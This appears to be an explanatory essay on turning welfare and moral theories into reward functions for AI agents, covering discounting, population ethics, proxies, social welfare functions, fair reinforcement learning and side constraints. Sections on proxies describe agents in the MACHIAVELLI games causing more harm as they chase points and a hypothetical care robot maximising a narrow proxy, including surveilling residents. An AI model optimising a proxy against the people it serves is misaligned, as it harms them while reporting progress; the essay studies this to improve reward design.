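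Economists have long argued about the rate at which governments should discount the future. The usual formula is δ + ηg, where g is the rate of economic growth and η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The term δ is *pure time preference*, which gives later welfare less weight just because it is later. If the reward is already in units of welfare, only δ can justify a discount factor γ below 1. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *We must discount, but how much?* reports the argument that any δ above zero is indefensible because it violates impartiality. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys arguments on both sides.

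A designer who accepts impartiality can still use a γ below 1 to account for the chance that the world, or the task, ends before the next step, but she should then set γ by estimating that chance instead of tuning it. Alternatively, she can set γ to 1 and stop counting welfare at a fixed time, as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) does. This gives no weight to anything after the cut-off.

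### When an act changes who exists

Harsanyi points out that maximising the sum of utilities is equivalent to maximising their mean when the number of people is fixed. When the number varies, the two objectives can favour different choices. Suppose a planning program must choose between a settlement of 10 people with a welfare of 8 each and one of 25 people with a welfare of 4 each. A reward for total welfare favours the larger settlement (100 versus 80), while a reward for average welfare favours the smaller one (8 versus 4).

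The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*. *Population Ethics* states it as the claim that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. For example, a million people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100 million, while 101 million people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 101 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, on the total view, enough extra lives can compensate for any loss in quality of life.

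Worse, a careless encoding of the average view, such as maximising average welfare at each step, can reward a machine for letting people die. If three patients have welfare levels of 9, 6 and 3, their average is 6. If the third dies and drops out of the state, the average rises to 7.5. The designer can prevent this by averaging over everyone who ever lives and counting each life as a whole, but then the reward depends on people who are no longer in the state.

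The zero point also matters under the total view, although it didn't for the concert ticket. In the planning case, subtracting 2 from everyone's score gives totals of 60 and 50, and the smaller settlement then ranks higher. Zero is supposed to mark a life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing, but few ordinary measures of welfare have a zero with that meaning.

### Proxies and their exchange rates

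In practice, designers rarely measure welfare itself. They use a *proxy*, something easier to observe that they hope will rise and fall with it.

| Proxy | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | A fixed penalty for each listed harm | How long and how well the victims would have lived |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Years of life, each multiplied by a health score | Loneliness, grief or lost freedom in a healthy person |
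| Game payoffs | Points set by the game's author | Anything that earns or costs no points |
| Annotated welfare | Readers' judgments of who gains or loses in a scene | People who do not appear in the scene |

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes quality-adjusted life years as a rough measure of health that people often use as an indicator of welfare. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. Suppose a rescue robot can save either two people of 85, who would each live five more years at 0.8, or one person of 30, who would live fifty more years at 0.9. Counting deaths favours saving the two older people, but counting quality-adjusted life years favours saving the younger person, who would gain 45 compared with their combined 8.

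Any proxy that adds up different harms sets an exchange rate between them. In an example from Kolker and colleagues, the reward is −100 for a death and −10 for an injury, so ten injuries equal one death, which they say does not match intuition. A driverless car with this reward would kill one person to avoid injuring eleven. Changing the injury reward to −1 makes a hundred injuries equal one death. If avoiding deaths takes strict priority, no number of injuries equals a death, but the car must then accept any number of injuries to avoid the smallest extra risk of a death.

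Sometimes the exact exchange rate makes little difference to the decision. Kolker and colleagues discuss Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house. If he waits for his delivery, due in two hours, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both do. At −10 per death, stealing scores −5 and waiting scores −8.4. These scores omit the wrong Hal does to Carla by breaking in. But the ranking would reverse only if the break-in scored below −3.4, making it more than a third as bad as a death, and few people would defend that. A designer can run this check on any proxy by finding the exchange rate that would change the decision and asking whether anyone believes in it.

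### Annotated welfare in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses among listed actions. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes. Annotations include the player's power, thirteen kinds of ethical violation such as killing and deception, and changes in the welfare of other characters. The welfare question covers the "well-being, happiness, and pleasure" of each stakeholder in the scene, so it combines concepts that philosophers distinguish.

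*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the benchmark's *disutility* as the number of scenes in which other characters lose welfare, which simplifies these annotations further by ignoring the size of each loss. Three scenes with losses of 1 each give a disutility of 3, while one scene with a loss of 50 gives 1. A utilitarian would add up the losses, subtract any gains, and judge the second playthrough worse.

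Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent to score points in each of ten games. They set disutility at 100 for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Share of available points | Disutility |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 177 |
| Trained on points, with penalties for predicted harm | 27.7% | 106 |
| Trained on points, then steered equally by harm classifiers | 15.6% | 102 |

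*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* introduces steered agents, whose behaviour is adjusted after training without retraining. A classifier estimates how likely each available action is to have some harmful feature, and the agent then chooses using an equal mixture of its own action probabilities and the classifier's. Steering did barely better on disutility than the older method of penalising predicted harm during training, and it reduced the agent's points far more.

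These averages hide large differences between games. For the agents trained on points, the standard deviation of disutility across the ten games was 152. The classifiers also reproduce the annotations imperfectly. The disutility classifier caught 91% of the harmful choices, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.22. This implies that only about one in eight of the choices it flagged was harmful.

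Reducing one kind of harm could increase another. Killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a murder. Someone who counts only violations cannot tell whether the trade was worthwhile without also measuring how much each act hurts.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the annotations for a different purpose, to work out what a small language model would have done in altered circumstances. It treats them as descriptions of the kind of action the model chose, such as a dishonest or harmful one.

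### Hand-set numbers against modelled ones

Most designers set reward values by hand. Rigley and colleagues cite a review in which collision penalties in driverless-car research ranged from −10 to −1,000, and an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward for a grid of just sixteen squares. They propose instead taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use.

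To test this, they simulated drones on 20-by-20 grids, with five grids for each of three tasks. They compared five hand-set rewards with one modelled reward on every grid, for a total of 90 runs.

- A drone dropping disaster aid should go where need is greatest. The hand-set rewards gave a bonus for entering hotspots. The modelled reward multiplied predictions of deaths, people affected and damage costs, based on population, area and GDP.
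- A drone crossing a game reserve should leave wildlife undisturbed. The hand-set rewards penalised scaring animals away, and the modelled reward used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predator and prey populations change.
- A drone carrying a defibrillator should arrive quickly. The hand-set rewards penalised delay, and the modelled reward used the formula 0.549 × t^(−0.584) for the patient's chance of survival after t minutes.

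The modelled reward did best in the game reserve, where the drone disturbed no wildlife on any of the five grids and the hand-set rewards did significantly worse. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of five grids, but some hand-set rewards beat it. In the defibrillator task, it only matched the best hand-set rewards.

The survival formula distinguishes between delays that a flat penalty per minute treats alike. Under the formula, a delay from one minute to two lowers the patient's chance of survival by about 18 percentage points, while a delay from ten to eleven lowers it by less than 1. This difference would matter if a drone had to choose between two patients, but with a single patient the shortest route is best under both rewards, so it is unsurprising that they tied.

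Three features of the experiments weaken the comparison slightly. A single programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards. In the defibrillator task, the hand-set agents used a γ of 0.6 and the modelled one used 0.9, so the reward was not the only difference between them. In the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues graded the drones with the same damage model that supplied the modelled reward. This should have favoured the modelled reward, so the mixed result there counts more against it.

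Modelling also shifts some choices to other parts of the reward's design. The disaster reward multiplies its three predictions, so it treats a 10% rise in damage costs as exactly as bad as a 10% rise in deaths. Rigley and colleagues say they assume the three matter equally, but a utilitarian would want to know how much each matters to the people concerned. They also subtracted a constant so that no step scored above zero, because the drone might otherwise circle high-value squares to collect reward. Suppose three villages have needs of 5, 4 and 4. Visiting all of them relieves 13, but subtracting 5 from each score makes the visits worth 0, −1 and −1. The reward therefore favours a route that stops only at the first village, although a utilitarian would want the drone to visit all three.

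### Weights inferred from people's choices

Instead of choosing the weights, a designer can infer them from what people do. The Moral Machine, an online game, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, analysed 12,478,340 of them, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each of twenty types of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a weight u, and adds up the weights on each side to get v. The probability of saving the left side is

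P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)).

If the left side's total is 1 higher, for example, the model predicts that 73% of people will save it. Agrawal and colleagues fitted several versions to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
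| A separate weight for each type | 73.2% |
| The same, with terms for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

Agrawal and colleagues call the third model "Utilitarian" because it adds up utilities. Most utilitarians would still reject it as a guide to action, since it lets social status affect how much a person counts. If the weights were 1 for a girl and 0.4 for an old man, for example, a car using them would save one girl over two old men, while a car with equal weights would save the two men. The inferred weights predict people's choices well, but those choices reflect ideas about desert and status as well as welfare.

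People also do not seem to add up fixed weights. In one dilemma, the car could save a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally only by swerving and hitting a cat that was crossing legally, and 78% of participants saved her. The fourth model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues raised its accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the neural network's, by adding terms for six kinds of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young. A character's influence on the decision therefore depends on who is on the other side, which cannot happen in a utilitarian sum.

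### What happens when a machine maximises the proxy

A proxy that tracks welfare well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it when a machine maximizes the proxy. Suppose a robot divides ten hours a day between residents' bodily comfort (a hours) and keeping them company (b hours). Both contribute to welfare with diminishing returns, modeled as √a + √b, but the reward measures only comfort, √a.

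| Hours on comfort | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the proxy and welfare rise together, so anyone checking the robot after a modest improvement would be satisfied. Beyond five hours, the robot increases comfort by giving up company that was worth more. Similarly, training the agents in MACHIAVELLI on points raised their disutility along with their score.

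A proxy can diverge from welfare even when it leaves nothing out. If every measurement equals welfare plus a random error, the act with the highest measurement is likely to have a positive error, so its measurement overstates its welfare. The overstatement tends to grow with the number of acts the machine compares.

If the designer is unsure which measure of welfare is right, she can give each one a probability of being right and maximise the weighted average. This helps in the robot's case even if her probabilities are poor. If she gives comfort a probability of 0.9 and company 0.1, the robot spends about 9.9 hours on comfort and welfare rises from 3.16 to 3.49. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it spends about 8.4 hours on comfort and welfare is 4.15, not far below the maximum of 4.47.

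The gain depends on how each measure grows with the hours spent. If the designer had counted hours, the robot would maximise 0.7a + 0.3b by spending all ten hours on comfort, and welfare would be 3.16 again. So besides including a second measure, the reward must reflect that the last hour of comfort is worth less than the first hour of company. The measures also need common units, as people's ratings do.

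Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from two harms at once, weighting them equally, and found fewer violations overall. This modestly supports using several measures, although the results varied a lot. The method also relied on a classifier for each harm. Residents of a care home value privacy, but if none of the robot's measures includes it, the robot may improve its score on every measure by watching them round the clock.

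## Social welfare functions: summing, giving priority to the worse off, and equalising

Measuring each person's welfare gives a designer a list of numbers, but a reward must be a single number. A *social welfare function* turns the list into one score for the group. The utilitarian sum is one such function. It ranks 14 units for one person and 1 for another above 7 units each. Someone who agrees that only welfare matters can still reject that ranking and choose a function that gives more weight to those who have less.

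For N people with welfare levels w₁ to w_N, the main candidates are:

- The *utilitarian sum*, w₁ + … + w_N.
- The *prioritarian sum*, g(w₁) + … + g(w_N), where g is a concave function: it always rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. The square root is an example.
- *Maximin*, which scores an outcome by the level of the worst-off person. *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.
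- The *Nash product*, w₁ × … × w_N, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining.
- The *generalised Gini function*, which sorts the levels from lowest to highest and adds them with weights that shrink along the way.

Suppose a machine can bring about one of three outcomes for two people. In the Gini column, the lower level has a weight of 0.7 and the higher one 0.3.

| | Sum | Sum of square roots | Nash product | Maximin | Gini |
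|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (14, 1) | **15** | 4.74 | 14 | 1 | 4.9 |
| B: (9, 4) | 13 | **5.00** | **36** | 4 | **5.5** |
| C: (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 | 25 | **5** | 5.0 |

The Gini ranking depends on the weights. A would come first if the lower level's weight were less than 0.625, and C would come first if it were more than 0.8.

Prioritarians face a similar choice, because they have to decide how quickly g flattens. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a case of Thomas Nagel's, with numbers added by Derek Parfit. A father can move to the city, where his sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits his healthy child. The city gives the healthy child 20 and the sick child 10, while the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30, as do the sum of the square roots and the Nash product (225 to 200). A function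 that bends more sharply, such as −1/w, narrowly favours the city (−0.150 against −0.151). A designer who is sure that the father should choose the city therefore needs a function that gives the sick child much more priority than the square root does.

### The axioms that separate them

All these functions are impartial, meaning that swapping two people's levels leaves the score unchanged. Economists distinguish the functions by four further conditions:

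- *Pareto*: if nobody is worse off in x than in y and somebody is better off, x is better.
- *Pigou–Dalton*: it is an improvement to move welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if nothing is lost on the way, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected.
- *Separability*: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of people who fare equally well in both.
- *Continuity*: if x is better than y, it stays better after any small enough change in people's levels.

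| | Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product (levels above zero) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | Only weakly | No | Yes |

The Nash product has the same row as the prioritarian sum because it is equivalent to one. Multiplying levels ranks outcomes in the same way as adding their logarithms, and the logarithm is concave.

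Maximin fails the Pareto condition because it scores (5, 5) and (5, 100) the same. Leximin satisfies it but is extremely sensitive to small differences. It ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), yet ranks (0.999, 3) below (1, 2). Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, say that the sum seems to give the worse off too little priority and leximin too much.

The Gini function violates separability because a person's weight depends on her rank. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, and two people can have either (3, 11) or (6, 6). If a third person has 20 either way, the unequal option scores higher, by 51 to 50. If she has 0, the equal option scores higher, by 18 to 17. A prioritarian would object that the third person's level is irrelevant, since nothing the machine does affects it. Egalitarians tend to accept that it matters, because they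 care how people fare relative to one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that an impartial ranking must be prioritarian if it depends only on welfare and meets all four conditions. This narrows the choice of formula but leaves open the reasons for choosing it. Another theorem shows that any such ranking can also be written as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. For the square-root function, one suitable penalty is 3.76 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which gives adjusted totals of 11.24, 12.5 and 10 and the same ranking as before.

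An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore program a machine in the same way and still disagree about why it acts well, so the designer's view can't be inferred from the score. Egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit objected that they must then see something good in making the better-off worse off, even when this helps nobody. Prioritarians avoid this objection because they don't value equality in itself.

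### Where zero lies

Suppose the designer decides that she set the zero of welfare too high, and adds 10 to every level in the example. The outcomes become (24, 11), (19, 14) and (15, 15). Nobody's gains or losses between outcomes have changed, but the square roots now add up to 8.22 for A, 8.10 for B and 7.75 for C, so the prioritarian function ranks A first instead of B. This happens because the square-root curve is straighter at high levels, which makes the function more like a plain sum. The Nash product is still higher for B than for A, by 266 to 264, but it would be higher for A if she added more than 11 instead of 10. The other three rankings stay the same.

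Prioritarians therefore need to know where zero is. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, presses the point against the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who favours a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−p) / (1 − p),

where p is above 0 and sets the strength of the priority (at p = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm). Setting p to 1/2 gives twice the square root, and setting it to 2 gives −1/w.

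If zero marks a neutral life, as it did for the total view, a life of unrelieved suffering has negative welfare, which has no real square root. Some Atkinson functions accept negative numbers but give absurd results. At p = 3, a life at −1 scores −0.5 and a life at −2 scores −0.125, so the machine could raise its score by making a miserable person more miserable. The Nash product has a similar defect, since two people at −5 score 25, the same as two people at 5.

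Setting zero at the worst possible life would avoid negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that there is such a life, because one can always imagine more suffering. Another proposal resets zero for each decision, to the lowest level that anyone would have under any available option. In Nebel's counterexample, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a planner can raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. With zero at the lowest level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the sum of square roots is higher for helping both (2 against 1.73). If a third option would lower both by 100, zero drops to that level and the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sum is then higher for helping Bob alone (20.15 against 20.10). Adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the decision, so anyone who can add such options can manipulate the machine's choices.

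The functions differ in what else they need from the measurements:

| Function | What the welfare numbers must establish |
|---|---|
| Sum | How large one person's gain is compared with another's |
| Atkinson functions | The same, and a meaningful zero |
| Maximin and leximin | Only who is better off than whom |
| Generalised Gini | Who is better off than whom, and how gains compare |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero for each person |

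The Nash product is unusual in that it does not require a common unit across people. Suppose the first person's scale is inflated and all her numbers should be halved. The sum then ranks B first instead of A, and maximin ranks B first instead of C. All three Nash products halve, so B stays first.

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) use this feature to argue for the Nash product. They adapt four axioms to reinforcement learning and prove that only the Nash product, or a rescaling of it that keeps the order, satisfies all four. Three of the axioms resemble impartiality, Pareto and continuity. The fourth says that only the ratios between people's levels matter, and the Gini function and maximin both violate it. The result depends mostly on this fourth axiom, which is far from obvious. It implies that raising someone from 1 to 2 matters as much as raising someone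 else from 50 to 100. A utilitarian would reject that, and so would a prioritarian whose g is not the logarithm.

### Group welfare under risk

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether to combine people's welfare levels before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a machine using maximin can toss a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), or choose (4, 4) for certain. If it combines first, each result of the toss scores 0, so the toss has an expected score of 0. If it averages first, each person's expected welfare is 5, so the toss scores 5. The certain option scores 4 either way, so the machine chooses it under the first method and the toss under the second.

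Economists call the first method *ex post* and the second *ex ante*. The order makes no difference to the utilitarian sum, which gives the toss 10 and the certain option 8 on both methods. For concave functions, such as the prioritarian sum, maximin and the Gini function, the *ex post* score is never higher than the *ex ante* score. The Nash product as written is not concave, and a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) scores 50 *ex post* but 25 *ex ante*. Its Nth root, which ranks outcomes without risk the same way, is concave and gives this toss 5 on both methods.

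John Harsanyi argued for a combination of principles that favours the sum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains, his theorem supports utilitarianism if one assumes that:

- the group's ranking of risky options follows expected value;
- an option that gives everyone better prospects is better;
- people count equally;
- each person's prospects are as good as her expected welfare.

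Each of the other positions gives up at least one of these assumptions.

Peter Diamond, another economist, rejected the first in 1967 because he thought it fairer to toss a coin for an indivisible good, like the kidney in the earlier example, than to hand it to one person. An *ex post* function cannot rank the coin toss higher, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same score, and averaging two equal scores gives that score again. An *ex ante* function can, because it compares each person's expected welfare, which is (5, 5) with the toss and (10, 0) without it.

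However, once the coin has landed, the machine must choose between giving the good to the winner and tossing again, and these options have the same scores as before. It will keep tossing unless its score takes account of the earlier toss.

Adler maximises the expected value of a prioritarian function, as Nebel notes. With square roots, the certain (4, 4) scores 4 and the toss scores 3.16, so Adler's method recommends the certain option even though the toss gives both people higher expected welfare. He can accept this as a consequence of caring about how people actually end up. Or he could reject the fourth assumption and say that the value of each person's own prospects should be discounted for risk. If each prospect is valued by its expected square root, the certain option is better for both people, by 2 to 1.58, and the conflict disappears. The *Notes* confirm that, in general, replacing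 expected welfare with the expected value of a concave function turns Harsanyi's argument into one for prioritarianism.

### Why step-by-step updates fail

A reinforcement-learning agent that serves several people can receive a separate reward for each person at each step. Let G be the list of each person's total reward over an *episode* (one run of the task from start to finish), and let W be the social welfare function. The *ex post* objective is E[W(G)], and the *ex ante* objective is W(E[G]).

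Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the *ex post* objective because a policy that is unfair in every episode can still count as fair on average under the *ex ante* one. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, choose the *ex ante* objective. Which is more suitable depends largely on what an episode represents. If it is one day of deliveries to customers who come back every day, each customer gets the average over episodes, so *ex ante* fairness is probably enough. But if an episode is the allocation of a kidney, there will be no other episodes to make up for an unfair outcome.

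Both objectives cause problems for ordinary learning methods. In *Q-learning*, the agent estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works when the best next action does not depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but with a non-linear W it may. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has already earned (10, 0) for two people and has one action left. The Gini weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

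| Last action | Score of the new rewards alone | Final totals | Score of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Gives (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent that ignores the past chooses (5, 5) and leaves the second person behind. The loss can be much larger, as in a problem that Fan and colleagues constructed. Chance gives 1 unit to one of n people, and the agent then gives 1 unit to everyone except one person of its choice. If the agent remembers who was lucky, it can leave that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. Without that memory, it has only a 1 in n chance of leaving out the right person. If it chooses wrongly, someone ends up with 0, which makes the Nash product 0.

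Under the *ex ante* objective, an agent doesn't need memory if it can choose actions at random. But Siddique and colleagues show that the best policy depends on where the agent starts. A policy that is best from the first state may choose an action in the second state that is not best for an agent starting there, as in the coin-tossing problem.

### What the algorithms do instead

Most fair algorithms store a list of expected future rewards for each action, one entry per person, and apply W only when choosing. In Fan and colleagues' *Welfare Q-Learning*, the agent also keeps a running total R of what each person has received, and at step t it chooses the action with the highest

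W(R + γᵗQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the list of expected future rewards. This handles the Gini example above correctly. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates settle down, but not that the resulting policy is the best one, and sometimes it is not. The rule combines the real past with an average future. If the coin toss is a single action, its Q is (5, 5), so the agent prefers it to (4, 4), although the *ex post* objective favours the certain option under both maximin and the Nash product.

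No efficient algorithm is likely to solve the *ex post* problem exactly for the Nash product. Fan and colleagues prove this using an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time. Finding the agent's best policy would also find the best division of the items, and even getting arbitrarily close to that division is computationally intractable. The *ex ante* version is much easier, because giving two people an equal chance of an item counts as giving each of them half.

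Another approach adds the running totals to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a step that brings rewards r as

W(R + r) − W(R).

In the Gini example, the starting totals score 2, so giving (0, 10) earns 8 and giving (5, 5) earns 5. These rewards add up to the group score of the final totals, just as Bowling and colleagues' history-based rewards add up to the utility of a history. Ordinary methods then work, but the state space grows quickly. If each of four people's totals can take 100 values, each original state becomes 100 million.

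Siddique and colleagues argue that only the *ex ante* objective properly ensures fairness. Yet by their own theorem, these summed rewards equal expected group welfare, which is the *ex post* objective. Under maximin, an agent trained on them would earn an average of 0 for the coin toss, not 5.

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the agent's action probabilities to raise its score. For the Gini function, the 2020 algorithms estimate each person's expected total, sort the totals, and give the most weight to changes that help whoever currently has the lowest total. This targets the *ex ante* objective and lets the agent randomise.

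Running totals of each person's welfare usually start from zero in each episode, which sets the zero point by accident. A care robot that resets its totals every morning gives a resident no extra priority for having been neglected the day before. Prioritarians usually care about welfare over a whole life, so they would want the starting totals to reflect the available information about how each resident has fared so far.

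### Results from 2020 to 2026

The experiments all use simulations, and they often count the welfare of species, roads or crops rather than people. In 2020, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer tested the Gini function on three tasks: protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights where four roads meet, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. The function gave each party half the weight of the next worse-off one. In all three tasks, agents trained on the Gini function scored higher on it than the same algorithms trained on the sum, and their results were more even, but their average was somewhat lower. In the traffic task, agents that could randomise their actions did better than those that could not.

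Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning on a taxi that serves several routes and on an agent that gathers gold, gems and swords. Over 50 runs, it had the highest average Nash score in both tasks. In the taxi task, an agent that maximised a weighted sum, with the best weights they could find, had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash score, because it kept to the easy routes. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, the weighted-sum agent switched to swords and left the gems. The Welfare Q-Learning agent gathered about the same mixture as before, as expected, because the Nash function doesn't need rewards to share a common unit.

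In June 2026, Siddique, Li and Cao published methods that learn policies for many sets of Gini weights at once, so that users can choose the weights after training. They compared these with three older methods on the otters and abalone task, a resource-gathering task, and advertising for seven products. Their agents had the highest Gini scores in all three, and agents that tracked past rewards generally did better than the others. They also measured *hypervolume*, the range of good trade-offs that a set of policies covers. In resource gathering, their best method scored 24.4 and the best older one 17.5. There was no real difference in advertising, where the scores were 10.62 and 10.55, each with a spread of about 2.

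The July 2026 paper *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* describes a way to make an existing agent fairer without retraining it. A separate network estimates how each action will affect the Gini score, given the totals so far, and the method raises the probability of actions with high estimates. With the otters and abalone, the adjusted agents produced the most even populations and the best results for the scarcer species, even compared with agents trained on the Gini function.

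A harder task had four crops that regrow at different speeds. These are the average rewards for agents based on PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm:

| Agent | Total | Worst-served crop | Best-served crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Trained on the sum, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted agents as both fair and efficient. The agents were more efficient, but it is hard to call them fair when the worst-served crop received 0.03 out of 804. The network that guides the adjustment learns mostly from the behaviour of the original agent, which almost never harvested the neglected crops. This may be why the adjustment helped those crops so little.

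Training on the Gini function did not reliably solve the problem either. Of the three algorithms that Siddique and colleagues tried, only PPO gave every crop a substantial share. With the other two, the worst-served crop still averaged a reward of less than 0.1. The PPO agent's total reward was 31% lower than that of the agent trained on the sum, and its worst-served crop's reward varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 around an average of 52.

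## Duties as penalties, limits and priorities

A machine that maximises any of these welfare functions will harm someone whenever the harm improves the group's score. Deontologists object that some acts are wrong even when they bring better results. Limits that rule out such acts are called *side constraints*, and designers have four main ways to encode them.

| Encoding | What the agent does |
|---|---|
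| Finite penalty | Maximises E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ − cVₜ)] |
| Limit on expected violations | Maximises E[Σ γᵗRₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗVₜ] ≤ τ |
| Removal of the forbidden action | Maximises E[Σ γᵗRₜ], using only actions with no chance of a violation |
| Lexical priority | Minimises E[Σ γᵗVₜ], then maximises E[Σ γᵗRₜ] among the policies that tie |

Here Rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t, and Vₜ is 1 if the agent violates the duty at that step and 0 if not. The designer chooses the penalty c or the limit τ. An MDP with such a limit is a *constrained MDP*.

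Suppose a courier robot must not injure pedestrians. A shortcut through a crowded square gains it 2 units of reward but carries a 1% risk of injuring someone. If the penalty for an injury is 100, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the robot takes the shortcut. Over a hundred trips, it gains 200 units and injures one person on average. A penalty of 300 would keep it out of the square, but it would still accept a 0.5% risk for the same gain, and it would take an action certain to injure someone if the gain were 301.

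An infinite penalty has the opposite fault of forbidding every act with any risk of a violation, because one per cent of infinity is still infinite. The robot might injure someone even on the quietest street, or by standing still where a person could trip over it. All its options then score minus infinity, and it has no basis for choosing among them.

A limit on expected violations lets the agent commit violations up to that limit. Suppose a robot can save 10 minutes a day by trespassing in a garden, and its limit is an average of 0.3 trespasses a day. Its best policy is to cross the garden with probability 0.3 each day. No fixed penalty makes this the only best policy. If the penalty for each trespass is equivalent to losing less than 10 minutes, the robot crosses every day. If the penalty is greater than that, the robot never crosses, and at exactly 10 minutes it is indifferent. But someone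 who thinks trespassing is wrong doesn't think the robot may do it three days in ten, as the limit allows.

Removing forbidden actions works well when the agent knows for certain which actions violate the duty. For example, a courier robot can be kept out of gardens by removing the action of turning in at a garden gate. But every move the robot makes has some chance of injuring someone, so removing every action that might violate a duty not to injure would leave it with no actions.

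Under lexical priority, any amount of the first consideration outweighs every amount of the second. If avoiding risk comes first, the agent can always act, because it can pick the least risky option even when none is safe. However, benefits then matter only when risks tie exactly, which they seldom do. A robot delivering insulin would choose a route that has a 0.99 in a million risk of injury and arrives too late over one that has a 1.00 in a million risk and arrives in time.

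### Duties under risk

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives a duty absolute weight must choose among three views of acts that might violate it. If any chance of a violation makes an act wrong, nearly every act is wrong, since even a trip to the shops might break a promise you have forgotten. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to violate the duty, the duty almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third view sets a threshold probability t. An act is wrong whatever its benefits if its chance of violating the duty is above t, but a large enough benefit can justify it if the chance is below t.

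Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the threshold view with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting him will save them, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to shoot him if he is innocent, and the threshold t is 5%. If there are two such skiers on two slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which exceeds the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden even though each shooting is permissible.

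Duties to bring something about have the reverse problem. In Huemer's example, you have $20,000 to give away, and you believe that producing a masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance slightly below t of producing a masterpiece. Each gift is a mistake on its own, but you ought to make both together.

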